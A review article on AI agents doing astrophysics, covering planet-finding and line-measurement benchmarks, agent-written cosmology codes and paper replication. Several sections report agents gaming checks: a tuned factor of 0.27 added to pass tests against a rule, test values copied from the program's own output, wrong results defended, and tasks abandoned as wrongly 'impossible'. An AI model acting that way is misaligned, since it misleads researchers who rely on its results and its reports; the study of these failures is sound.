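The distance modulus column already assumes a value of H₀. To calculate m − M, whoever made the table had to choose a value of M, and that choice depends on H₀. *First Results from the La Silla-QUEST Supernova Survey* (2016) notes that the M it quotes for its own supernovae is only appropriate for the H₀ used to calculate their distances. For Union2.1, the fitted M is about −19.32, assuming H₀ = 70. The agents therefore fitted distances that already assumed H₀ = 70 and got 70 back. The midpoint of the prior is also 70, which makes the two explanations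 easy to confuse.

The uncertainty in H₀ is small because the fit averages 580 supernovae. Each scatters by about 0.2 magnitudes, so the average should be uncertain by roughly 0.01 magnitudes, which corresponds to 0.34 in H₀. This uncertainty measures how precisely the fit can recover the assumption built into the distance moduli. Adding 0.21 magnitudes to every modulus would lower the fitted H₀ to about 63.6 without changing ΩΛ or the quality of the fit.

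Even the ΩΛ result looks more certain than it should. The agent reported an error of 0.019, but the published result from these supernovae alone is 0.705, with an error of about 0.04 once systematic errors are included. The Supernova Cosmology Project's *Introduction to the SCP Union2.1 Compilation* provides a separate file that describes how systematic errors affect the supernovae together, but the prompt included only the simple table.

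### Finding planets with Stargazer

In *STARGAZER*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on finding planets from the motion of their stars. A planet pulls its star slightly back and forth, and astronomers can measure the star's changing speed from its light. The agent receives a list of times, speeds and errors, along with the star's mass, and has to work out how many planets there are and describe their orbits.

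The test has 120 tasks, 100 with simulated stars and 20 with real ones. Difficulty rises with the number of planets, the noise and gaps in the data. The agent can run Python code and submit several answers, and after each one it learns which criteria it has met. To pass, a single answer must meet all four:

- The typical gap between model and data is at most 1.5 times the median measurement error.
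- The model beats a flat line on the Bayesian information criterion, BIC = −2 ln L + k ln N, where L is the likelihood, k the number of free parameters and N the number of measurements. A lower value is better.
- The submitted planets match the true ones closely, with a score of at least 0.8.
- The number of planets is right.

The first two criteria concern the fit, and the last two concern the planets. Outperforming a flat line is easy, since a two-planet model will fit better than a flat line even when the star has three planets. The last two criteria overlap. Under the published formula, each missing or extra planet lowers the matching score by 0.25, so an answer with the wrong number of planets fails both.

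Liu and colleagues also ran programs that don't use a language model. One searches for the strongest repeating signal, fits an orbit to it, and adds another planet if that lowers the BIC by more than 10. The table gives the percentage of simulated tasks that each program or agent passed. The agents' percentages are averages over three runs.

| System | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-codex | 80.0 | 30.8 | 4.2 |
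| GPT-5.3-codex with written advice | 74.6 | 53.2 | 25.6 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 71.7 | 35.0 | 5.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro with written advice | 100.0 | 56.7 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 5.8 |
| Classical program | 95.0 | 35.0 | 5.0 |

Without advice, the best agent passed 80% of the easy tasks, and no agent passed more than 6% of the hard ones. The classical program did better than the agents on the easy tasks, such as those with a simple one-planet system, and about as well as the agents on the rest.

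Some models were also tested with a short written guide based on successful runs by another model, Claude Opus 4.6, on easy tasks. With the guide, GPT-5.3-codex passed about five times as many hard tasks as the classical program, but two weaker models gained nothing on the hard tasks or got worse.

Liu and colleagues attribute most of the gain to efficiency. Each run had limits on time and on how much text the model could process, and most agents finished fewer than 6% of the hard tasks within those limits. Figures on the *Stargazer* project page by Liu, Zhang and colleagues support this explanation. A third of GPT-5.3-codex's answers to hard tasks matched the true planets, but it passed only 4.2% of the tasks, so most of its runs must have ended without an answer. The low scores on hard tasks are therefore partly a result of the limits, and an astronomer could allow more time.

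Some models finished the tasks but gave wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to hard tasks met each of the two fit criteria 96.6% of the time, but only 3.4% matched the true planets. A user who judged those answers by their fit would have accepted nearly all of them.

All eight models scored zero on the 20 real systems in all three runs. Every answer fit the data better than the flat line, and 40% met the required closeness of fit, but none matched the published planets. The nearest attempts had the right orbital periods but overestimated how strongly the planets pull on their stars. Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents fall well short of human researchers, who had solved all these systems "under the same condition".

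That comparison is too harsh on the agents because they received anonymous data, while the astronomers knew which star they were studying and could use other observations of it. Some of the benchmark's answers are also uncertain. Its own list describes the planets of the star GJ 581 as contested. The star HD 10180 appears twice with the same 190 measurements, once with five planets as the correct answer and once with seven, so no single answer can be right both times.

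Several of the real systems have one large planet and a strong signal, including 51 Pegasi, where astronomers found the first planet around a Sun-like star in 1995. It is surprising that the agents failed on all of these after scoring 80% on easy simulations. Real data are harder to analyze, and the 51 Pegasi measurements come from six instruments with different zero points. Liu and colleagues checked the published orbits with an established fitting program, but they don't report how their classical programs scored on the real systems. Without that score, it's hard to tell how much of the failure is due to the agents and how much to the test.

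### Why a good fit can give the wrong planets

One reason is that an oval orbit can imitate an extra planet. Suppose a planet has period P and changes its star's speed by up to K in either direction. If its orbit has a small eccentricity e (0 for a circle, larger for a more stretched orbit), the star's speed is approximately

v(t) ≈ K cos(θ + ω) + eK cos(2θ + ω)

where θ = 2πt/P and ω describes the orientation of the orbit. The second term repeats twice per orbit. A separate planet on a circular orbit with half the period and a pull of eK would produce the same term.

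With K = 10 m/s and e = 0.2, the second term has an amplitude of 2 m/s. The next term in the expansion, which would distinguish one eccentric orbit from two circular ones, is only 0.45 m/s. If each measurement has an error of 1 m/s, a few dozen are barely enough to detect it. The single-planet model then has the better BIC because it has fewer parameters, even if the star has two planets.

Something similar probably happened in a failed run that Liu and colleagues describe. The simulated star had planets with periods of 76, 112 and 167 days, and the agent, built on GPT-5-mini, had 43 measurements. It settled on two planets, with periods of 111.7 and 164.5 days. The typical gap between its model and the data was 1.08 m/s, close to the noise of 0.93 m/s. The agent submitted ten answers, most of them nearly identical, and never tried a model with a third planet.

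Both periods are within 2% of true periods, so it seems likely that the agent found two real planets and that the fit distorted their orbits to absorb the third. Half of 167 days is about 84 days, close to the missing planet's 76. The simulated observations last at most four times the shortest period, or about 300 days here, and the two signals drift apart by less than half a cycle in that time. Liu and colleagues instead call the two periods aliases, meaning false periods that arise when real signals combine with each other or with the timing of the observations.

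Aliases are common in real data. If a telescope observes a star once a night at the same hour, a planet with a period of 4.23 days produces the same measurements as one with a period of about 1.31 days, because their frequencies add up to one cycle per day. Stargazer's simulated observation times are random, which weakens this effect, so agents that practice on the simulations may be poorly prepared for data from a real telescope.

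A successful run by GPT-5.2 shows what the agent in the failed run could have done. The star had two planets, with orbital periods of 31.2 and 117.6 days. GPT-5.2 first fitted a single planet and got a period of 300 days, the longest it had allowed. It took this as a sign of trouble, looked for a pattern in the residuals and found a signal near 31 days. It then fitted two planets together and got periods of 31.1 and 116.6 days. The run took 11 steps and used less than a tenth as much text as the failed run.

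### Measuring stellar lines with Egent

Agents have done better where ordinary software does the calculation and the language model only inspects the result. Ting, Saad and colleagues (2025), in *Egent*, describe such an agent for measuring dark lines in the spectra of stars. Atoms in a star's atmosphere absorb light at particular wavelengths, and the strength of each line helps astronomers work out how much of an element the star contains. They measure this strength as the equivalent width:

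W = ∫ (1 − F/F꜀) dλ

F is the observed light at wavelength λ, and F꜀, the continuum, is the light there would be without the line. The difficult parts are estimating the continuum and separating overlapping lines. An expert may spend months on a study of 100 stars.

In Egent, a conventional program fits a standard line shape to every known line within a small window. If a fit fails simple checks, the program sends a plot to a language model, GPT-5 or the smaller GPT-5-mini. The model can have the program refit the line with a narrower window, an extra line or a different continuum, or it can flag the line as unreliable. The model is never given the expert's value, so it can't steer the fit towards it.

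Ting and colleagues compared the results with one expert's measurements of 18,615 lines in 84 spectra. The typical difference was 5 to 7 mÅ (thousandths of an ångström, a unit of wavelength), or about 11 to 12% of the average line strength. In one crowded region, the automatic fit differed from the data by 12.9 times the noise. GPT-5-mini or GPT-5 then chose three narrow stretches with little absorption to set the continuum, which reduced the difference to 1.66 times the noise.

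Most of the accuracy, however, comes from the conventional program. Without a language model, the program produced 10,134 acceptable measurements with a typical difference of 5.4 mÅ. With GPT-5-mini, it produced 12,359, or 22% more, and the typical difference rose to 5.8 mÅ. The model left the measurement unchanged in 71% of its inspections. Its main contribution is more usable lines, which helps because astronomers average over many lines for each element.

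The error bars on GPT-5-mini's measurements are too small. Only 32% of the measurements agreed with the expert's within the stated error, compared with the expected 68%. The expert also had to choose a continuum, which explains some of the disagreement, so the true coverage is probably higher than 32%. Ting and colleagues advise treating the stated error as a lower bound and adding up to 5 mÅ for systematic effects.

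The warnings also missed most of the large disagreements. Of the lines whose measurements differed from the expert's by more than 10 mÅ, GPT-5-mini flagged about 11% and GPT-5 about 23%. Some of these differences reflect another reasonable choice of continuum, which a check of the fit can't detect. Still, a user can't assume that an unflagged line is within 10 mÅ of an expert's measurement, since about 28% of unflagged lines were not.

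Whether Egent's accuracy is good enough depends on the purpose. In some spectra, its line strengths were about 7% lower overall than the expert's, which lowers the estimated amount of an element by roughly the same fraction. That may not matter in a survey of many thousands of stars. But the expert's measurements came from a project that looks for differences of about 2% between pairs of stars, partly to find stars that have swallowed a planet. A 7% offset in only one star of a pair would hide a difference that small.

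### Results from newer models

In June 2026 the Stargazer project page still listed only the original eight models, and Rawat and Flek's calculations used an even older model. Other kinds of tests suggest that current models would do better on well-defined work. *OSWorld-Science* (2026) includes three tasks with astronomy software, one involving a light curve, the record of an object's changing brightness. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 completed all three, and GPT-6 Astra completed two. Each model had only one attempt per task, so this difference is little evidence that one model is better than another.

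In a larger test, *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (2026) measures how well language models extract limits on dark matter from 329 papers. Physicists publish these limits as curves that show which kinds of dark matter particle an experiment has ruled out. An agent running on Claude Fable 5 classified the type of particle interaction correctly in 99.7% of cases. Its curve covered the right range and agreed with the reference in 52.6% of the cases that allowed a comparison. A fixed sequence of steps using the same model did so in 20.9%, so the agent's freedom to choose its own steps clearly helped.

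Agents have had similarly mixed results with gravitational waves, the ripples in space produced by merging black holes. *gwBenchmarks* (2026) scored 13 agent configurations. On a task about the fading signal after a merger, five agents chose the same standard method for interpolating between known values and reached errors of about one part in a trillion. Their errors were identical down to the last bit, so their agreement was no more informative than a single result. On another task, which called for an analytic model, the agents built elaborate formulas that were not accurate enough for research.

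Problems that leave the form of the answer open are harder. *Unsatz* (2026) tests whether agents can find the law behind a set of data without being given its mathematical form. It is not an astronomy test, but an agent faces a similar problem when it doesn't know how many planets a star has. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of 80 problems, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, and no other agent solved more than 24. When these two agents tried the problems again, about one in five outcomes changed, so a single run is weak evidence even with the best models.

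An agent may also fit the data correctly and then draw the wrong physical conclusion. White (2026) tested this in *ASTRA* with filaments, long strands of gas in which stars form. The agents had to fit a relation to the measurements and compare it with the value expected for a filament in equilibrium, where pressure balances gravity. They fitted the relation as well as White's system, which derives the equilibrium value from basic physics. But they rarely derived that value, and identical runs split evenly on the physical conclusion. In six further runs, White supplied a wrong equilibrium value, and the agents adopted it every time.

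## Can agents write and run cosmological simulations and theory codes?

Most of the agents in those tests relied on software that people had written, but in 2026 several astronomers had agents write the software. A theory code calculates what a telescope should observe for given parameter values. As the template example showed, even a 1% error in its predictions can noticeably shift the fitted parameters.

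### CLAX-PT

*Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) documents one such project in detail. Nguyen, a cosmologist, had Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code write CLAX-PT, a program that predicts the galaxy power spectrum, a measure of how strongly galaxies cluster at each scale. In the simplest theory, ripples in the density of matter grow independently of each other. CLAX-PT adds the next order of approximation, in which they interact. An older program, CLASS-PT, already does this calculation, so Nguyen used it as the reference code.

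The work took 57 sessions over 12 working days and produced about 2,100 lines of code. The tests were written before the code, and each function had to match CLASS-PT's output. Because each session started with no memory of earlier ones, a shared log recorded what had worked and what had failed. Nguyen also barred the agent from using "fudge factors", numbers tuned to make a test pass, and required it to test the code at several sets of cosmological parameters.

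Nguyen lists 15 problems and counts ten that the agent solved alone, two that it solved with a hint, and three that needed the physicist. The appendix lists only nine coding errors that the agent fixed alone, and the tenth item appears to be a change in how one test measures error. Most of the ten were errors in copying the reference, such as a grid with even spacing where CLASS-PT uses logarithmic spacing. The tests showed a clear mismatch, and the agent traced it by comparing intermediate results. The hints concerned results of the wrong overall size, which had been missed by tests that compared only the shape of a curve.

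### A design that could not represent the physics

The agent got stuck on an effect that depends on direction. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies with a slight preference for one particular separation, which appears as wiggles in the power spectrum. Since then, the motion of matter has blurred that separation. The blurring multiplies the wiggles by exp(−Σ²k²), where Σ is the size of the blur and k is larger for smaller scales. Astronomers infer a galaxy's distance from its redshift, and the galaxy's own motion changes the redshift, so the blur is larger along the line of sight:

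Σ²(μ) = [1 + f(2 + f)μ²] σᵥ² + f²μ²(μ² − 1) σ²_BAO

Here μ is 0 for a ripple running across the line of sight and 1 for a ripple running along it. The growth rate f describes how fast structure forms, and the two σ terms measure how far matter has moved. Σ² is (1 + f)² times as large along the line of sight as across it. At the redshift Nguyen used, f is roughly 0.7, which makes this factor about 2.9. At a scale where the wiggles keep 61% of their strength across the line of sight, they keep only 24% along it.

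Cosmologists summarise the dependence on direction with a few weighted averages called multipoles:

P_ℓ(k) = (2ℓ + 1)/2 · ∫₋₁¹ P(k, μ) L_ℓ(μ) dμ

L_ℓ is a standard polynomial, and ℓ is 0, 2 or 4. If the damping is the same in every direction, it can be taken outside the integral. The rest is a polynomial in μ, so a programmer can work out the integral once and store the answer as a table of fixed numbers, which is how the agent designed its code. But when the damping depends on μ, the exponential stays inside the integral and the answer changes with both scale and cosmology, so a table of fixed numbers can't reproduce it.

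By session 24, the three spectra calculated without galaxy motions were accurate to better than 1%, but the six multipoles were wrong by 8% to 86%. The agent spent the next 33 sessions adjusting coefficients, adding angular terms and trying other integration methods. Each change that improved one multipole made another worse. The agent avoided repeating itself by using the log, but did not learn from it that the approach was hopeless, because each attempt was new and sensible in itself.

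Early on, the agent had found that CLASS-PT contains two versions of the calculation, one with direction-dependent damping and a simpler one, and had chosen the simpler one. When Nguyen said the design might be wrong and asked it to reconsider, the agent defended the design and went back to adjusting coefficients. It turned to the other version only after Nguyen named direction-dependent damping. It then rewrote the code in a single session to calculate the spectrum at a set of angles and do the integral numerically, and the errors fell to 1–2% or less. Nguyen now recommends that a person step in after five to ten sessions without progress, which would have ended this episode around session 30.

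### How 0.27 passed every test

Two of the nine spectra were still wrong by 1% to 2%. The agent traced the error to this formula, which splits the spectrum into a smooth part and the wiggles:

P(k) = P_smooth(k) + exp(−Σ²k²) (1 + Σ²k²) P_wiggle(k)

The agent multiplied the correction in brackets by an adjustable number, tried values between 0 and 1, and found that 0.27 brought the largest error in every spectrum below 1%. All the tests passed, and it saved the change.

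The number 0.27 does not appear in CLASS-PT and was not derived. The formula was wrong because it still used the same blur in every direction. A weaker correction happened to hide most of this error for one set of cosmological parameters at one redshift, but other parameters would change the blur, and 0.27 would no longer be the right value to hide the error. The rule against fudge factors was in force, but the agent treated the number as an ordinary free parameter of the formula.

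Nguyen asked what the number represented in the theory, and the agent confirmed that it didn't represent anything. The proper fix, which came 50 minutes after the patch, was to use direction-dependent damping in this term too. It took three lines of code and no tuned numbers.

The rule about testing several cosmologies was also in force, but Nguyen writes that setting the number to zero exposed the patch instead, because other spectra then failed. That failure is weak evidence by itself, since removing a genuine physical term would also spoil the agreement. The missing derivation is much better evidence. Nguyen suggests requiring both checks whenever an agent introduces a tuned number. The paper gives no figure for the patch's error at other cosmologies.

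This is one project with one supervisor, who also classified the events. The log does not record who proposed each fix, so Nguyen assigned credit from memory, checked against the agent's own review of the log. A second pass over the events gave a different level of help in three of the 15 cases. Nguyen also stepped in only when the agent was stuck, so we can't tell from the record how often a physicist's advice would have made things worse. Nguyen concludes that the supervision rules mattered more than the model's ability. That may be right, but nobody repeated the project with a different model or without the rules.

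### spectroxide and its 950 tests

Baker, Liu and Mishra-Sharma (2026) had a weaker reference for checking their program, *spectroxide*, and read less of its code. The cosmic microwave background has almost exactly the spectrum of an ideal glowing body. Energy released in the early universe, for example by decaying particles, would leave tiny deviations from that spectrum, and spectroxide calculates them. The leading program for these calculations, CosmoTherm, is not open source, so the physicists had to compare their results with published formulas, plots and tables.

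Claude Code wrote the entire main program, roughly 12,000 lines, and more than 950 tests. The first version took about 21 hours of working time, followed by about three weeks of closer collaboration. The physicists judged the results mainly from plots and printed diagnostics and rarely read the code.

Five physics errors passed the full test suite. One error made a photon-producing process about 10¹¹ times too weak. It passed 375 tests because the agent had taken the expected values from the program's own output. A different process usually produces most of the photons, so the results looked normal until the physicists compared another kind of calculation with a published one. Checking units would have revealed the error sooner, because a coefficient that should have been dimensionless had units of volume.

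The agent also got the balance between emission and absorption wrong. It wrote the net rate as proportional to 1 − n, where n is the number of photons per quantum state. The correct factor is 1 − n(eˣ − 1), where x is the frequency divided by the temperature, in suitable units. This factor is zero in equilibrium, when n equals 1/(eˣ − 1), but the agent's factor is not. As a result, one of the program's central outputs was 0.66 instead of about 1.16.

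The agent left out the cooling of electrons by the expansion of the universe because it wrote −Λ(ρ − 1) where the correct term is −Λρ. Here ρ is the electron temperature divided by the radiation temperature, and Λ measures the expansion. With nothing else heating or cooling the electrons, the wrong version keeps ρ at exactly 1. The tests could not detect the error because they injected energies thousands of times larger than the missing signal. A physicist noticed it while reading the equation in the draft paper.

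The agent corrected the equation, and separate review agents found nothing more to fix. The results still disagreed with CosmoTherm's tables, but the first agent dismissed the discrepancy as expected. After a physicist checked the electron temperature directly, the agent found another error in the same calculation. It had defended wrong results before, a habit that Baker and colleagues consider the most dangerous for science because it actively hinders debugging.

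An AI review run by a journal referee later found two more defects, one in a Python copy of a calculation that the agent had already corrected in the main program. An automatic comparison of the two versions then found five more differences. The main solver's results did not change. But people had found all five original errors by comparing the program with published results or known physics, so errors may remain wherever nobody has made such a comparison.

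### Reviewing every change to galpy

*galpy with differentiable, accelerated backends* (Bovy 2026) describes a rewrite of galpy, a library used in more than a thousand papers to calculate the orbits of stars in galaxies. Between June and October 2026, Claude extended the library to run on graphics processors and to calculate derivatives. Claude delivered the work in 696 accepted batches, half of which changed fewer than about 180 lines, and Jo Bovy reviewed the new code before it entered the new version.

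For two weeks in the summer, while Bovy was away, the agent worked alone on getting galpy's existing tests to pass. Access controls prevented it from changing the released library or the automatic test setup. It added 74 batches of changes to a separate branch and reduced one list of failing tests from 100 to 15 in three days. It also introduced new errors, which it found and fixed before Bovy returned. Bovy later reviewed the branch and credits the success to a clear, limited goal that the agent could check.

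The old galpy was an unusually good reference. Apart from a few approved changes, its original calculations had to give the same output to the last bit, so more than ten years of testing by users still applied to them. The new code also had to pass all 4,462 existing tests, but a test could pass because the new code ran the old code instead of doing the calculation itself. Bovy found 220 tests where this happened without good reason, and the agent moved those calculations into the new code.

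The derivatives had no old version to match, so the agent checked them by changing an input by a small step, repeating the calculation and confirming that the answer converged as the step got smaller. In October it did this systematically for 761 derivatives. Nine groups of derivatives were silently wrong or missing, and those for one model of a stellar stream were off by up to a factor of 45. The project was then in its fifth month, so Bovy's review and the ordinary tests had presumably missed these errors. GitHub covered the automatic tests, which would have cost about $59,000 at list price. Bovy sent the agent about 2,500 messages.

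*Aether.jl* (Ho 2026) includes a similar record for a new code that simulates gas and magnetic fields. Across 60 sessions with coding agents, Ho accepted the result without correction in 20, changed course or asked for corrections in 39, and later undid the work of one completely. In one session, an agent copied a published method for slow gas flows but left out a pressure term, which cancelled the method's main benefit. The code still passed the standard tests with shock waves, where the flow is fast. Finding the mistake required a line-by-line comparison with the original paper.

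### From a published paper to a settings file

Even a correct code gives wrong results if its settings are wrong. An N-body simulation represents matter as particles and calculates how gravity moves them. A hydrodynamic simulation also follows gas. Both need a file with dozens of settings, such as the size of the simulated region and the density of matter.

*SIMAGENTS* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that takes simulation settings from a published paper. A physics agent reads the paper and lists the values. A software agent, which has only the manual for the simulation program MP-Gadget, checks the list, adds what the program requires and writes the settings file. The physics agent then reviews the file. A second round of discussion between the two agents gave the best results. A third agent writes code to plot the simulation's output.

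The researchers tested the GPT-4-based system on 41 published simulations. It found 99.55% of the required settings, and 97.80% of the settings it wrote were correct. The F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 98.67%. The table compares the system's average number of mistakes per simulation with those of two simpler methods.

| Method | Wrong values | Settings for the wrong kind of simulation | Invented settings |
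|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with paper and manual | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Two identical agents | 1.21 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| SimAgents | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.30 |

A score near 99% overstates reliability because one wrong setting can ruin a run. If an average of 0.46 wrong values per simulation were spread at random, about 37% of the files would contain at least one. Invented settings are easier to find than wrong values because their names do not appear in the manual.

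Zhang and colleagues show how one wrong value can change a simulation. A paper gave the width of the simulated region as 100 Mpc/h, or about 470 million light-years. MP-Gadget uses a unit 1,000 times smaller, so the correct value in its input file is 100,000. If the file contains 100 instead, the program gives no warning and simulates a region 470,000 light-years across, which is smaller than the dark matter halo of a large galaxy. The resulting picture looks so different that a cosmologist would probably notice. A matter density copied from the wrong column of a table would be much harder to notice.

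These scores measure only the settings files. The researchers ran and plotted just some of the simulations because they take so long. The system takes about two minutes and costs about $0.25 per paper, while a person needs hours or days, which leaves plenty of time for someone to check the file.

### Agents that run the simulations

Running simulations is still a planned feature of the blazar system AstroGenesis, according to Sahakyan and colleagues. *FermiLink* (2026) describes other agents that have already run simulations lasting several days, without human intervention, in about 50 software packages from chemistry to engineering. In a smaller test, guidance from human experts made the results more faithful to the originals.

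Tirapongprasert and Ho (2026), in *Agentic Systems for Calibrating Cosmological Simulations*, had Claude Sonnet 5 tune the simulation code MP-Gadget. Simulations with gas and stars include parameters that theory does not fix, such as the strength of the winds that exploding stars drive out of galaxies. Researchers adjust these parameters until the simulation matches observations, and each attempt requires a run that takes a lot of computing time. In an injection test, the agent had to match the power spectrum of a simulation with twelve hidden parameter values, to within the expected statistical noise. A separate program calculated the score so that the agent could not declare success itself.

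Over 20 trials, the agent needed a median of 8.5 runs, compared with 17.5 for a standard optimisation method. The agent had an advantage because it could also use the program's source code, a guide with experts' rules of thumb and a quick approximate calculator. Tirapongprasert and Ho have not yet tested which of these accounts for the difference.

The agent could match the spectrum without finding the correct parameters. It usually changed only two to five of the twelve, and some ended up further from their true values than they had started. This is another degeneracy, which any other method would also face. But a researcher who used the tuned simulation to study galactic winds could get the wrong answer even though the spectrum matched.

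Other fields offer more evidence about how the newest models fail. *OSWorld-Science* reports that Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and two other strong models failed eight times in total on engineering simulations of fluids, each time after the simulation program had started calculating properly. Weaker models often failed before that point. Across all models, 31 failed attempts ended because the agent chose to stop, usually with many steps left that it could have used to check the numbers.

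*MDGYM* (2026), a test with molecular simulations, counts silent failures separately. They made up 38% of GPT-5.5's failures and 22% of Claude Opus 4.8's, but only 6% and 1% of two other models'. GPT-5.5 didn't necessarily make more silent mistakes overall, but the figures suggest that as models get better at programming, a larger share of their remaining mistakes are silent.

### Checks for a simulation

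Some checks work even when nobody knows the right answer. A simulation should conserve whatever nature conserves. For an isolated cluster of stars, the total energy

E = Σ ½mᵢvᵢ² − Σ Gmᵢmⱼ / rᵢⱼ

should stay constant, where the second sum runs over all pairs of stars. *Nemesis* (2026), which presents a code for such systems, explains that a slow drift in energy artificially changes how the system evolves over long times. A common cause of such errors is a time step that is too long. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) gives an example in which a step of 3 femtoseconds corrupted the results of a molecular simulation without crashing it.

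A code must conserve quantities such as energy, but one that does can still be wrong. One of spectroxide's five errors returned absorbed energy to the radiation in the wrong form, so the total energy was right but the predicted spectrum was wrong. Bovy found a sign error in galpy's older code that cannot be detected by a standard check of whether a group of orbits keeps the same volume in position and velocity. An MP-Gadget simulation with a box 1,000 times too small would also conserve the right quantities.

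Another check is to repeat the run with finer resolution. A simulation divides space into cells, and its error should shrink in a predictable way as the cells do. If the error is e₁ with cells of width h₁ and e₂ with cells of width h₂, the order of convergence is

p = log(e₁/e₂) / log(h₁/h₂)

*Phlegethon* (2026), which presents a code for simulating the gas inside stars, includes a test with a collapsing cloud. The energy error fell from about 14% to about 2% when the cells became four times narrower, so the error scales roughly as the cell width to the power 1.4. An error that shrinks like this comes mainly from the limited resolution. If it stopped shrinking as the cells got narrower, that would point to a mistake in the equations or the code.

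Ho measured a convergence order of 2.7 for a smooth magnetic wave, which means that halving the cell width makes the error about 6.5 times smaller. The tests in Aether.jl require an order just below the measured value. Ho personally approves every tolerance, because an agent can make a failing test pass by loosening the tolerance.

This check can also miss errors. If the equations themselves are wrong, the results can converge to the wrong answer, and the mistake won't show without a known solution to compare against. For some systems, reaching convergence also takes a lot of computing time. The motions of stars that pull on each other are chaotic, so tiny rounding errors grow until the positions are meaningless. To get reliable reference solutions, *Validating direct solvers for Newton's gravitational N-body problem* (2026) used calculations with many extra digits, and a single run with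 100 stars took about 12 days. In larger simulations, researchers usually compare statistical properties such as the power spectrum rather than follow each particle.

Comparing a code with a second one can reveal wrong equations, provided that the second code's developers worked independently and someone checks the settings separately. Two programs that read the same wrong box size may agree perfectly. When two codes disagree, the error may be in the older one. While building the new galpy, Bovy and the agent made 40 batches of corrections to the old one, including fixes to wrong second derivatives for four models of a galaxy's gravity.

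## Can agents reproduce published astrophysics papers?

*ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) is a broader test, in which agents try to replicate whole published papers. It uses 20 peer-reviewed papers on subjects ranging from merging black holes to clouds on Mars. For each paper, the agent received the text, the data and a list of tasks, with 111 tasks across all the papers. Most tasks came from one of the paper's authors. Each task required the agent to produce one or more numbers. The researchers had removed these numbers and the paper's figures from the text.

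An answer counted as correct only if every number in it fell within a tolerance that the authors set to allow for random sampling and numerical effects. The authors also rated each task by how long it would take an astronomer who hadn't worked on the paper, from 1 (a few minutes) to 9 (several weeks). The average rating was 4.1.

One of the easiest tasks uses a catalogue from the Gaia satellite, which measures the positions and motions of stars. The agent has to count the stars that have a measured speed along the line of sight, a parallax more than five times its error, and a distance of at most 250 parsecs from the Sun within the plane of the Galaxy. Parallax is the small shift in a star's position as the Earth orbits the Sun. If a star has a parallax of p thousandths of an arcsecond and lies at an angle b above or below the plane, its distance within the plane is

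d = (1000 / p) · cos b parsecs

The correct count is 864,268. An agent that omits the cosine gets a plausible count that is too low because it excludes some stars far above and below the plane.

One of the hardest tasks comes from a paper on Abacus, a program for N-body simulations. The agent has to write the program's gravity calculation from the description in the paper. It divides a box of particles into 11 × 11 × 11 cells. For particles in the same cell or the 124 nearest ones, it adds up the individual forces, which follow the usual 1/r² law down to a small separation ε. Below that, in simplified units, the force is

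F(r) = [10 − 15(r/ε) + 6(r/ε)²] · r/ε³

This keeps the force from becoming infinite when two particles almost coincide. The bracket equals 1 at r = ε, so the two formulas give the same force. For more distant particles, the program uses a faster approximation that treats the contents of each cell as a group. The agent then compares its forces with those from the very precise Ewald summation method and reports the median error as a fraction of the force. The published answer is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, or about one part in 90,000. An agent that wrote a more accurate program could fail this task, because the test also measures how faithfully it follows the paper's method.

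### Average and best attempts

Ye and colleagues tested seven models from 2025. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 22% on average and 39% when only its best attempt counted. The paper's abstract gives a best score under 20%, probably because it describes an earlier round in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 led with 19.3%.

The gap between 22% and 39% means that Sonnet 4.5 could produce many of the results, but not every time. Christine Ye, who led the project, explains in a blog post, *candid thoughts on ReplicationBench* (2025), that an early mistake can spoil nearly all the later calculations for a paper. An astronomer with new data can't pick out the best attempt without knowing the answer, so the 22% average is a better guide than the 39% score to what a single run will produce.

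In the earlier round, Sonnet 3.7 submitted answers to 93% of the tasks, but only about a quarter of those answers were right, so most of its failures were wrong numbers rather than missing answers.

### How the agents failed

Other agents gave up early. OpenAI's o3 answered 69% of the tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro 51%. Agents often stopped because they wrongly believed that a task was impossible or needed more computing power than they had. Sonnet 3.7 kept going about twelve times as long as o3.

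The agents also had technical problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't write a program fast enough to process the large files from one set of simulations. Claude Sonnet 4 got stuck in a loop and called its Python tool more than ten times without giving it any code to run.

The agents also simplified methods or misunderstood them, which is much harder to notice. Sonnet 3.7 made such a mistake with a paper on disturbed gas in galaxies. The hydrogen lines in these galaxies' spectra have a narrow part and a broad part, and the paper is about the gas that produces the broad part. In the first task, the agent separated the two parts reasonably well. In the second, it had to estimate how much dust dims each part, using the brightness ratio R of two hydrogen lines:

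E = 2.33 · log₁₀(R / 2.85)

A larger E means more dust. A ratio of 4 gives E = 0.34, and correcting for that much dust more than doubles the brightness of the redder line under common dust laws. The agent was instructed to reuse its earlier fits, but it fitted each line again with a single curve and recorded the broad part as "not detected", although it hadn't looked for one. A later step combined the speed and brightness of the broad part with the dust correction from the single-curve fit, so the final estimate of how much gas flows out was wrong. One of the paper's authors found the mix-up by reading the code.

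In another case, o3 replaced the paper's formula for Bayesian evidence with a different one. Bayesian evidence is the constant Z in Bayes' rule, and it is higher for models that fit well without unnecessary terms. The paper used it to compare calibration models with different numbers of terms. o3's curve rose steeply and fell slowly, as it should, but peaked in the wrong place. A researcher who used that curve to choose a model would have chosen the wrong one, though the expert who reviewed the run thought, fairly, that it had captured the "spirit" of the task.

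According to other experts quoted in the blog post, one agent fitted emission lines over a wavelength range that didn't include all of them, so its χ² didn't measure how good the fit was. Another skipped a fit and estimated the values "via visual inspection". Ye found that agents usually disclose such shortcuts in their code comments, but that many other errors were beyond her understanding.

### Guessing and copying

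Models may have seen these papers during training, so they might already know some answers. To test this, Ye and colleagues removed the tools for running code and made the models guess every answer. No model got more than 8.3% right, well below the 22% that Sonnet 4.5 scored with tools. But o4-mini scored about 8% both with tools and by guessing, so its score is weak evidence that it could replicate anything. The researchers caution that having seen the papers during training could have a larger effect than this test shows.

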